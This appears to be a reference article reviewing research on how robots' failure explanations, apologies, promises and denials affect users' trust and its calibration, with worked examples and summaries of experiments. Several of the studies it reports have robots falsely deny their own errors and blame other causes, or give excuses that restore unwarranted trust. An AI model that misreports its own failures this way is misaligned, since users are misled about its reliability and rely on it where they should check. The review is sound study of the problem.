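# Failure explanations and calibrated trust in robots and AI systems

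## Trust, failure and repair

In research on robots and other automated systems, trust repair is anything a system says or does after a failure to regain a user's trust. Researchers took the idea from studies of how people mend trust with one another, and since about 2015 a growing number have applied it to robots, self-driving cars and AI agents. Most of the repairs they study are short verbal apologies, promises, denials or explanations.

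One mistake can introduce all four. In an online simulation that Esterwood and Robert built for *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021), a robot and a worker load boxes together in a warehouse. A screen shows the serial number of the box they need. The robot fetches a box from a pile and holds it up, and the worker compares the numbers and either approves the box for the conveyor belt or rejects it. The robot brings the wrong box three times out of ten. Esterwood and Robert chose that rate because earlier work suggested that automation improves performance only when it is right more than about 67 per cent of the time.

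After each wrong box, the robot speaks one scripted line. The apology is "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." The promise is "I'll do better next time and get the right box." In the denial, the robot claims it picked the correct box and blames something else. The explanation is "I see, that was the wrong serial number." The versions differ only in this line, while the error and the chance of another one stay the same.

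### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The team loses only one point when someone approves a wrong box, but trust in the technical sense requires that some loss be possible. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Being able to predict someone is not enough. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust that boss with bad news.

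Lee and See, who applied this literature to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004), preferred to define trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They wanted to separate trust from intention and action because, on their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Here, trust means a user's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake, which is close to both definitions.

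Reliance is whether the user then follows the system, checks it or overrides it. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a worker who doubts the robot may still let boxes through unchecked because time is short.

A system's trustworthiness is the extent to which it deserves people's reliance. Studies often measure users' perceptions of it on three components that Mayer and colleagues drew from a scattered literature. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so colleagues may trust an analyst with technical work but not send them to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The components can vary separately. For example, a would-be mentor may be expert and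 honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who will then hesitate to confess a mistake.

Ability, integrity and benevolence are awkward terms for a robotic arm, so Lee and See adapt them to automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using it for that. Under this scheme, an explanation of why the robot picked the wrong box is information about process.

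In practice, researchers measure users' opinions of a robot with a questionnaire. Esterwood and Robert had participants rate nine items at the end of the task to score the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. A higher score means that users think better of the robot, but checking whether they are right requires comparing their ratings with the robot's actual record.

A trust violation is an event, here a failure, that lowers a user's trust. In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022), Esterwood and Robert sort violations in human-robot interaction (HRI) by the same three components: ability, integrity and benevolence. An unintended mistake, such as picking the wrong box, violates expectations of ability. A robot that acts against its teammate after promising not to violates integrity, and one that undermines its teammate to serve somebody else would violate benevolence.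 Failures of ability matter most here because a good explanation might help a user foresee them.

### What each reply is meant to change

An apology expresses regret and admits guilt, openly or by implication. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) describes it as working through forgiveness, in which the listener still knows that the robot erred but holds it against the robot less. A promise is a commitment to do better, and it moves attention from the past to the future, a mechanism Esterwood calls forgetfulness. A denial rejects the blame and shifts it elsewhere. Esterwood classes it as misinforming because it relies largely on inaccurate information. An explanation gives the reasons for what happened and, if it repairs trust, does so by informing the listener, who comes to understand the failure. Esterwood presents all four mechanisms as hypotheses.

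The four repair strategies also overlap more than their names suggest. A denial usually blames something other than the robot, which makes it a sort of explanation, and in the warehouse it is a false one because the robot did pick the wrong box. The definition of an explanation sets no minimum for what the reasons must contain, so "That was the wrong serial number" can count as one even though it restates the error without saying how it happened. The sample explanation in the literature review is better because the robot says it missed an object due to an uncalibrated sensor, but a worker can do little with that without some way to see when a sensor is out of calibration.

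If the robot instead reported trouble reading serial numbers on glossy labels, the worker could check for gloss before approving the next box. Gloss would be a failure condition, a circumstance in which the system is much more likely to fail.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, propose that how a repair works depends on this difference in content and on the listener. They treat trust repair as an attempt at persuasion and apply the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology about when people weigh the substance of a message and when they respond to its surface. If a message contains real information about the error, and the listener has the motivation and mental capacity to work through it, trust recovers by what the theory calls the central route. An apology or a bare denial contains little to work through,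 so thinking harder about it would change little. Trust may still recover by the peripheral route, because the listener takes the message at face value.

Pak and Rovira expect trust repaired through the central route to last and to strengthen when the repair message is repeated, whereas trust repaired through the peripheral route should be short-lived and weaken with repetition. They also stress that the message alone does not determine which route a listener takes. If a self-driving car swerves and only apologises, a passenger who saw the pothole can supply the missing explanation. Distraction or time pressure can also push a listener onto the peripheral route even when the message is detailed.

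Both routes end in recovered trust. Persuasion has succeeded at that point, but it remains open whether the trust ought to have come back.

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If the warehouse robot gets about seven boxes in ten right, a worker who expects that rate is well calibrated.

Overtrust is trust beyond what the system's capabilities warrant. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is the opposite error. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

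Resolution is high when trust rises and falls with the system's capability, and low when capability varies widely but trust hardly moves. If the robot misreads far more labels in a dark aisle than in a bright one, a worker who approves boxes with equal confidence in both has poor resolution, even if that confidence is right on average. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that attaches to a particular function of a system or follows its changes from one moment or situation to the next. Resolution here has a broader meaning: how far a user's trust differs between any cases in which the system's reliability differs.

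People do not make these distinctions automatically. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe how people tend to extend their distrust of one faulty system to similar systems that work well.

A repair can raise trust while making it match the robot's reliability less well. Suppose a robot gets seven boxes in ten right, but after seeing it get one wrong, a worker expects only six. If an apology raises that expectation to nine, a trust questionnaire would record a success, but the worker's estimate is now less accurate. It is also more dangerous, because someone who expects nine right boxes in ten will probably check fewer of them. Conversely, a loss of trust can make expectations more accurate, as when a worker who expected no mistakes expects a few after a failure. Restoring the old confidence would undo that improvement.

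In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) left out of their survey any study that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation. They argue that one cannot judge whether extra trust was appropriate without knowing what the system could do.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) defines trust repair as behaviour that aims to increase trust, and trust dampening as behaviour that aims to reduce it, such as a warning that the robot may do badly under present conditions. Calibration is the process of bringing perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. The paper also counts a lucky success as a trust violation, since it too departs from what the user had reason to expect.

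Their catalogue of methods lists explanations both as a way to repair trust and as a method of transparency. As a repair, an explanation gives the cause of an error without admitting fault. As a method of transparency, explaining failures means telling users the nature of errors, why they occur and what they mean given the system's intended use. A single explanation could serve either purpose, depending on its content and on what the user learns from it.

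A calibration-preserving repair moves trust towards the system's actual reliability, case by case, rather than simply raising it. This reference uses the phrase for the standard it applies, though it is not an established term. It fits a little awkwardly with de Visser and colleagues' usage, because the standard asks for dampening in some cases and repair in others. If a robot reads matt labels well and glossy ones badly, a repair that meets the standard restores trust for the matt labels and leaves it low for the glossy ones. Average trust might end up higher, lower or unchanged, so it cannot show on its own whether a repair has met the standard.

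An apology does not distinguish the cases a system handles well from those it handles badly, so it can calibrate trust only by luck, when the system happens to deserve the restored trust in every case. A promise does somewhat better if the robot improves, because the user is then right to expect more. But the user cannot tell beforehand from the promise whether the robot will improve, or on which boxes.

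### The question and the rival answers

The question is whether explaining a failure can teach users when the system fails, which an apology, a promise or a denial cannot do. Users could then rely on the system where it works and check it where it does not. An explanation that taught them this would change which boxes they check, while one that only made them feel better about the robot would just raise trust.

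Some people think failure explanations help users calibrate their trust, because a user who hears why the robot failed gets a better idea of its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Others suspect that explanations work as excuses, making a failure more acceptable, as they do between people, and restoring the user's confidence without helping them predict the next failure. Still others think the wording matters much less than performance, because users watch what the system does, and a run of successes, or another failure, will soon outweigh whatever the robot said.

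The disagreement is about four questions that evidence can help answer. One is how much trust explanations restore compared with the other three replies. A large effect would count against the view that performance matters most, but it would not show whether explanations inform users or just excuse the failure, since a good excuse also restores trust. To find that out, researchers have to test whether users learn the conditions under which the system fails, by looking at what they check and what they accept without checking.

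The informing view also requires the system to be able to explain its own failure accurately. An explanation is faithful if it states the actual causes of the behaviour, but an unfaithful one can still sound plausible. It matters, too, whether users can tell them apart. A worker who believes a false explanation that blames glossy labels will inspect the glossy boxes carefully and approve the matt ones without reading them, including those the robot got wrong.

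## The view that explanations teach users when a system fails

A worker beside a robot that sometimes makes mistakes has to decide for each box whether to look at the label. To decide well, the worker needs information about that particular box, which an explanation of an earlier failure might provide. The argument for failure explanations has the following premises.

1. To rely on a system well, a user needs to know when it errs, and not only how often.
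2. An apology or a promise contains no information about when it errs.
3. An explanation can name the failure condition.
4. A user who has learned the failure condition will check the right cases.

The argument assumes only that some explanations identify when a system fails, so one that does not, such as "I see, that was the wrong serial number", does not refute it. But each premise holds only in certain circumstances.

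### When the premises hold

Knowing when a system errs is useful only if its reliability varies and the user can see the relevant difference in time to act. If the robot misread one label in five regardless of how the label looked, that rate would be the most useful thing a worker could learn. Where reliability does vary, general scepticism is a poor substitute for knowing which outputs to doubt. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time, and divides good reliance into following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

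The claim about apologies and promises is close to true by definition. An apology tells someone who missed a failure that it occurred, but only someone who saw the cause, like the passenger who saw the pothole, can work out the condition under which the system fails. General warnings also leave out that condition. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI help. A standing disclaimer reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest generally did no better. This result counts more against the informing view, because highlighting directs attention to particular places.

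An explanation can name a failure condition only if the system, or someone who has examined it, has identified one. It must also describe the condition in terms the user can observe. Most explanations from AI systems give reasons for a single answer rather than describing failures, and these reasons can make users more likely to agree with the answer whether or not it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

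Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, distinguish explainable AI, which aims to describe why a system produced an output, from behaviour descriptions, which state patterns in a system's outputs. A behaviour description might state, for example, that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53 per cent of the time. A failure explanation supports the argument only as far as it describes a pattern of this kind.

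To check for a failure they have learned about, users have to remember the condition, recognise it in a new case and know what to do next. In the warehouse, comparing the serial numbers always settles the matter, but elsewhere someone may suspect that the AI is wrong and still be unable to find the right answer. Cabrera and colleagues therefore want descriptions to be actionable, meaning that they help a user decide whether and how to override the system. They also want descriptions to be short and limited to common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant alerts.

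Cabrera and colleagues treat describing a known failure condition as an interim measure while developers improve the system, because developers often cannot remove the failure. Repairing one fault in a neural network may create others, the training data that would help can be expensive, and some practitioners avoid updates for fear of breaking something that works. The description needs revising after each update, because the update can change where the errors occur.

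### What a true explanation is worth

Suppose a robot reads 80 matt labels and 20 glossy ones. It reads 76 of the matt labels (95 per cent) and 4 of the glossy ones (20 per cent) correctly, or 80 per cent overall. Checking a label takes one minute and always catches an error, while an uncaught error wastes ten minutes later.

If a user believes that the robot is right with probability *p*, they can expect to lose an average of 10 × (1 − *p*) minutes by leaving a label unchecked. Checking takes one minute, so they can expect it to save time on average whenever *p* is below 90 per cent.

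Four users have different beliefs about the robot. One knows its average accuracy, expects 80 per cent on every label, and so checks everything, which takes 100 minutes. Another has heard a reassuring apology, expects 95 per cent on every label, and so checks nothing. All 20 errors get through, and 200 minutes are lost.

A third user has heard "I misread glossy labels" and now expects 20 per cent accuracy on glossy labels and 95 per cent on matt ones. Checking the 20 glossy labels takes 20 minutes, and the four errors among the matt labels add 40, for a total of 60 minutes.

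The last user has heard "I misread torn labels", which is false. Five labels are torn, and the robot reads them with average accuracy. The user checks those five, catches one error and misses 19, for a total of 195 minutes. This user thinks they know the robot's weakness, but has saved only five minutes compared with the user who heard the apology.

| Belief about the robot | Labels checked | Errors missed | Minutes | Brier score |
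|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80% of all labels | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Right on 95% of all labels | 0 | 20 | 200 | 0.18 |
| Right on 20% of glossy labels, 95% of matt | 20 | 4 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Right on 20% of torn labels, 95% of the rest | 5 | 19 | 195 | 0.20 |

The Brier score in the last column measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, over all labels, of the squared difference between the probability that the user gave to a correct reading and the outcome, which is 1 if the reading was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A user who gives every label 80 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For the user who knows about gloss, the matt labels contribute 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.038 and the glossy ones 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.032, for a total of 0.07.

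The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, we group the labels about which the user holds the same belief. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the user's belief about a group and the robot's actual success rate in it. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's actual success rate and the overall rate, so it is higher when the groups' success rates differ more. Uncertainty depends only on the robot's overall success rate, so here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for every user.

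A user who gives the robot an 80 per cent chance of being right on every label has no calibration error, because the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. This user also has no resolution, because all the labels are in one group, so the score stays at 0.16. The user who knows about gloss also has no calibration error, but has a resolution of 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.09, which lowers the score to 0.07. The user who believes that tears matter also sorts the labels into two groups, but the robot does equally well on both, so the resolution is zero.

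Averaged over the 100 labels, the first user and the best-informed user expect the same success rate, 80 per cent. A questionnaire with a single overall rating would not distinguish them, although one spends 40 minutes more than the other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies a distinction like that between calibration and resolution to studies of AI advice. It measures two losses against a rational decision-maker facing the same task, one from following the AI at the wrong rate and the other from failing to tell cases apart.

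The saving also depends on how much time an uncaught error wastes. If it wasted more than 20 minutes, the matt labels would be worth checking as well, and knowing about gloss would change nothing. So even a true explanation may be of little use where errors are so serious that people should check everything.

### Learning an error boundary by trial and error

The informed user in the example is told the condition under which the system fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how well people discover such conditions for themselves. Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the player could accept it or press a button that computed the correct one.

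Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not raise their scores by becoming better inspectors. To earn a high score, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

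In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. Bansal and colleagues trace how one worker learned this. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones and losing money. Later the worker learned to override the blue ones too, made one more mistake on a red one, and only then began overriding Marvin on all small circles. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45. If Marvin's first error had come with an explanation that it misjudges small circles, a worker who believed the explanation could have avoided most of those losses.

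Workers generally got closer to the best possible play as the rounds went on. Their scores depended on both Marvin's accuracy and the shape of the error boundary, including its parsimony, or how simply the rule can be stated. Teams scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a single combination of two features, such as red and square, than when they followed either of two combinations, such as red and square or small and circular. Scores also tended to be lower when objects had more visible features.

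A simple rule is easier to find because there are fewer alternatives to eliminate. With three features of two values each, there are 12 possible rules of the form "small and circular". With six such features, there are 60. If the errors can follow any two of the 12 rules together, there are 66 pairs to consider, even with three features.

The other property was consistency, which Bansal and colleagues call non-stochasticity. In the most consistent version, Marvin was wrong on every object that fitted the rule and right on every other. In two further versions, it was wrong on 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and right on all those that did not. Players in these three versions chose the better action more often over time, though they learned less easily when the errors were less regular. In the last version, Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the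 rule and 15 per cent of those that did not, and the share of players choosing the better action stayed close to 50 per cent.

When a system always fails inside a certain region and never outside it, a single observation can rule out a wrong guess about that region for good. When errors occur on both sides of the boundary, a failure outside the region or a success inside it looks like evidence against the true rule. Learning the rule also earns less. When Marvin was wrong on 15 per cent of the ordinary objects, accepting its answer on one of them earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when the boundary was consistent, so even someone told the rule from the start would have gained little from it.

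The experiment had 25 workers per condition, and the researchers excluded the quarter with the lowest scores to remove people who were not trying. That may also have removed some who tried and failed, so the results probably overstate people's ability to learn. The results support the premise that users need to know when a system errs, and suggest which failure conditions are easy to grasp. But nobody in the game received an explanation, so the experiment did not test how well users learn from being told. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing models whose errors are simple and consistent, sometimes even when those models are slightly less accurate. They also propose explaining error boundaries to users, and remark that an explanation of how a system works may not tell users when it will fail.

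### When errors have no simple pattern

An explanation can help users predict errors only to the extent that the errors follow a pattern. If the robot's 20 misreadings had fallen on labels at random, no visible feature would distinguish the misread labels from the others. No explanation that named a type of label could then bring the Brier score below 0.16, and the best policy would be to check all 100 labels. The robot could honestly say only "I misread about one label in five and cannot tell you which", which would tell users how often it errs.

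Real systems fall between the two extremes. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error boundary may look irregular. The model may get some cases wrong for the sake of a simpler general rule, the thing it predicts may be partly unpredictable, or the user and the system may see different features. Explanations can sometimes help with the third. If the robot fails on labels with a coating that makes them look slightly darker, an explanation that mentions the darkness lets the worker notice the pattern.

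Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Gloss scores well on both, since it covers 16 of the robot's 20 errors and has an error ratio of 16 to 4. Tears cover 1 of the 20 errors and have a ratio of 1 to 4. A broad category such as "difficult labels" might cover most of the errors and still be a poor guide, because it would also include many labels that the robot reads correctly.

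Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to large language models (LLMs), using questions already labelled by topic. They counted a topic as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the questions on it wrong. On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2 per cent. A GPT-4o user would have less to memorise but would be warned of only about one error in nine. The school topics may not capture every pattern in the errors, but the comparison suggests that as a system improves, a simple failure condition may account for a smaller share of its remaining errors.

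An error pattern can also be easy to state even when it is unlike anything a person would do. People sometimes describe AI as having a jagged frontier, meaning that it fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at ones they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether this makes people less willing to use AI. In their experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

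More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected a difference, and suggest separating how well a tool's failures match a user's expectations from how clearly the user sees where the tool fails. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on them without difficulty because their limits are clear. Both error patterns in the experiment followed the complexity of the diagram, so they may have been about equally easy to notice. If the suggestion is right, an explanation has to make clear where a system fails, but does not have to make the failures seem natural. The experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, which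 the researchers leave to future work.

### Telling users where a model errs

In several studies since 2023, users received descriptions of where a model errs. These studies are favourable tests of the idea because the descriptions mostly come from researchers who have the model's record on many cases, and users get them before or during the task. A robot explaining one failure to a colleague would usually have less information.

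Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer with a description of the AI's weakness, such as that it confuses two classes 80 per cent of the time. The AI was simulated and structured much like the label-reading robot. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. Descriptions appeared only on items from the two weak groups.

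People who had the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, reviews and birds. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task from that of people who had the same AI without descriptions, which is the more relevant comparison here. The descriptions helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone because they followed the AI's mistakes, while those who also saw the description did not follow them.

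The descriptions did not help with the suspicious reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but could not judge the reviews any better themselves. With satellite images, people were right about 90 per cent of the time without help, so there was little room for improvement. The descriptions made no significant difference to ratings of trust in any task, though people could get better at judging when to trust the AI without changing their overall rating.

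Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for patterns with an algorithm called IntegrAI. It looks for clusters of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they should not, or ignore it when they should rely on it. A language model then describes each cluster and refines the description by comparing it with counterexamples. In short lessons, users try a case, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the case's cluster, with the success rates of people and of the AI.

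On a test of spotting traffic lights in blurred road images, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2 to 82.6 per cent. The AI alone scored 79.0 per cent. Both groups had already seen a card listing the AI's accuracy by type of image, such as 62 per cent with one to four traffic lights and 90 per cent with more than five, so the lessons helped beyond the information on the card. Recommendations beside each image about when to use the AI, without any lessons, did not raise accuracy significantly.

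An earlier study by members of the same group gives a reason for telling people outright where an AI is weak. Its participants had to describe the weak regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, but that half performed significantly better than the rest.

The lessons did not improve accuracy on a second task, in which people used GPT-3.5 to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. Participants scored 75.0 per cent without the lessons and 74.4 per cent with them. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far better at the questions than the participants, who scored 52.8 per cent alone, and that its one-sentence explanations often expressed doubt already. People who cannot answer a question without the AI gain little from a warning that it may be wrong.

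Stringham and colleagues investigated where the method had failed. They found teachable patterns in the parts of MMLU that they examined. But when they compared IntegrAI's descriptions with the known patterns on a scale from 1 to 5, their highest average score was 3.25, a level at which descriptions often leave out something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, with scores close to 4 for some models.

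They also changed the measure from the accuracy of the final answer to whether people could anticipate the AI's failures. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after teaching. With Mozannar and colleagues' own descriptions, 18 of the 20 became better at anticipating failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the questions were the same both times and there was no untaught comparison group. The gain was also only in prediction, and the earlier study had found no gain in people's final answers.

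Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared explanations with another way of revealing failure conditions. Their experiment used data from 180 people working with a recommender system that sometimes erred. Some saw a one-sentence reason for each recommendation. The reason always supported the recommendation, and when the AI was wrong, it rested on considerations that were ambiguous or counted against the recommendation. Others saw the task context, the situational information the AI had used to make the recommendation.

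The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often, but those who saw the context were less inclined to over-rely on it and better able to identify the conditions in which it erred. The data for the context group came from earlier experiments, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the result fits the distinction between justifying an output and describing where outputs go wrong. It also suggests that users can sometimes work out a failure condition without an explanation if they can see the relevant circumstances.

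Teaching can also make people worse at recognising failures. In Stringham and colleagues' study, accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning and from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions they were taught to questions that did not clearly fit them. A worker who has been told about glossy labels could likewise apply that description to a laminated label, unless the explanation specifies what counts as glossy.

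## The view that explanations work as excuses

People often accept a reason for a failure without learning anything from it. When a colleague arrives late and mentions the traffic, the others usually mind less, even though they have no better idea of when the colleague will next be late. On the excuse view, most failure explanations from robots and AI systems work the same way, restoring the user's confidence whether or not the system deserves it.

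A true explanation can excuse a failure as well as an invented one. On this view, explanations should raise reliance by similar amounts on good and bad systems. If explanations instead inform users, reliance should rise on good systems and fall on bad ones, or at least on the cases the bad ones get wrong. A set of experiments from 2003 came close to testing this and remains the main evidence for the excuse view.

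### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) report three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A simulated decision aid, which the researchers presented as a "contrast detector", gave its own answer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to users, reports 219 students across the three studies and 200 slides.

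The instructions described how the detector worked and mentioned that it was not always accurate. Participants still began by rating it trustworthy and reliable.

In the second study, the researchers based the aid's accuracy on that of participants in the first. One version made half as many errors as those participants had, and another made twice as many. A bar graph showed running totals of each participant's errors and the aid's, so people with the better aid could usually see it outperform them. After seeing the aid make errors, participants distrusted even the reliable version and preferred their own judgement.

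This may be partly because some of a detector's mistakes look obvious to a person. Someone looking at the slide may easily recognize a shadow that fools a contrast detector. People who see the detector get an easy case wrong have some reason to doubt it on hard ones, even when the graph shows it doing better overall.

In the third study, participants learned that the aid might report a soldier who was not there because the shading from a tree sometimes looks like a human figure. After 100 slides, they also saw the aid's record so far. Knowing the reason for the errors raised trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted". Participants with the inferior aid relied on it as much as those with the superior one.

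Dzindolet and colleagues call relying too little on a good aid disuse and relying too much on a bad one misuse. The explanation reduced disuse but increased misuse. Suppose that people working alone misjudge 40 of the 200 slides, while the superior aid misjudges 20 and the inferior one 80. If the explanation persuades one person in each group to follow the aid on every slide, the person with the superior aid makes 20 fewer errors and the person with the inferior aid makes 40 more. At these error rates, an explanation that sways both groups equally adds errors overall unless good aids are at least twice as common as bad ones.

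Participants had no way to work out from the explanation which aid they had, because confusing shadows explain the errors of both aids, even though one erred four times as often as the other. They could have worked it out from the aid's record, which they saw halfway through.

### Attribution theory

One account of why a reason has this effect comes from attribution theory, a branch of social psychology that studies the causes people assign to events and how those causes shape what they feel and expect. Tomlinson and Mayer applied it to trust repair in a 2009 paper. Mayer had earlier helped develop the model of ability, benevolence and integrity.

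On this view, someone who has been let down looks for the cause and judges its locus (whether it lay inside or outside the other party), its stability (whether it will last) and its controllability (whether the other party could have prevented the outcome). Trust falls most when the cause seems internal and lasting, because it will presumably produce more failures. A controllable cause can also suggest bad will. Trust can return if the person comes to think that the cause was external, has passed or was beyond the other party's control.

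A robot that brought the wrong box could appeal to each of these. It could report that the warehouse database listed the wrong number, that its camera was smudged and someone has since cleaned it, or that the label was already torn when the box arrived.

These reactions are reasonable. If the camera really was smudged and is now clean, the worker ought to trust the robot again. But the features that make a cause forgivable differ from those that make it useful to know about. To decide which boxes to check, the worker needs to know about a cause that will recur and a visible sign of it. According to attribution theory, a recurring cause should keep trust low.

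| Explanation | Where the cause lies | Will it recur? | Repair that attribution theory predicts | What the worker can look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I misread glossy labels" | In the robot | Yes, on glossy labels | Weak | Gloss |
| "My camera was smudged, but it is clean now" | In the robot | No | Strong | Nothing |
| "The database had the wrong number" | Outside the robot | Perhaps | Strong | Nothing on the box |
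| "I am bad at reading labels" | In the robot | Yes, on any label | Very weak | Nothing in particular |

Only one explanation in the table would help the worker choose boxes, and it is likely to restore little trust. Designers who pick messages by their scores on a trust questionnaire would therefore tend to discard it, and would probably keep the smudged-camera explanation. If the robot goes on misreading glossy labels, a worker who believes the smudge was the cause is in the same position as the one who expected 95 per cent accuracy on every label and lost 200 minutes.

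Evidence that people respond to attributions in this way is mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Bai and Chen compared a robot's explanations for failure in a navigation task. Blaming external factors repaired trust the most, and attributing the failure to a lack of integrity repaired it the least, as the theory predicts.

Zhang's (2021) thesis describes an online experiment with 743 observations that combined three kinds of technical failure (logic, semantic and syntax) with four responses. The robot apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied the failure or did nothing. Attribution theory explained only part of the variation in trust, and the kind of failure and the response each had effects of their own. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind and reports that apologies in which the robot accepts the blame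 can do better than denials, and that a denial can do worse than silence.

So blaming an outside cause does not always help. One likely reason is that a robot that admits fault loses some of its reputation for ability but may gain some for honesty, while a robot that denies fault unconvincingly loses both. The excuse view still covers apologies that accept blame, because they restore trust without giving any information about the next failure.

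### Trust that cost people points

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which keeping trust high was clearly bad for the user, although the paper does not present it that way. Participants played a hospital worker who had to deliver medicines to patients' rooms while doing a separate counting task. In each of 60 rounds, they could send a robot or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After each failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else.

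The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a person's trust is either high or low and may change after each round. After a failure, someone with high trust kept it with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied fault, 0.83 after a short explanation, 0.74 after a long one and 0.67 after an apology and promise. Mangalindan and colleagues, in line with attribution theory, think denial succeeded because it shifted the blame. Someone with low trust never returned to high trust after a denial or a short explanation, and the probability was only 0.1 after a long one.

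A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100 and steering by hand always earned 30. With a 75 per cent success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half as much as steering. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to match steering. People in the model's high-trust state sent it on every simple delivery and on 91 per cent of complex ones, so the messages that kept trust high also kept people choosing the option that earned less on average.

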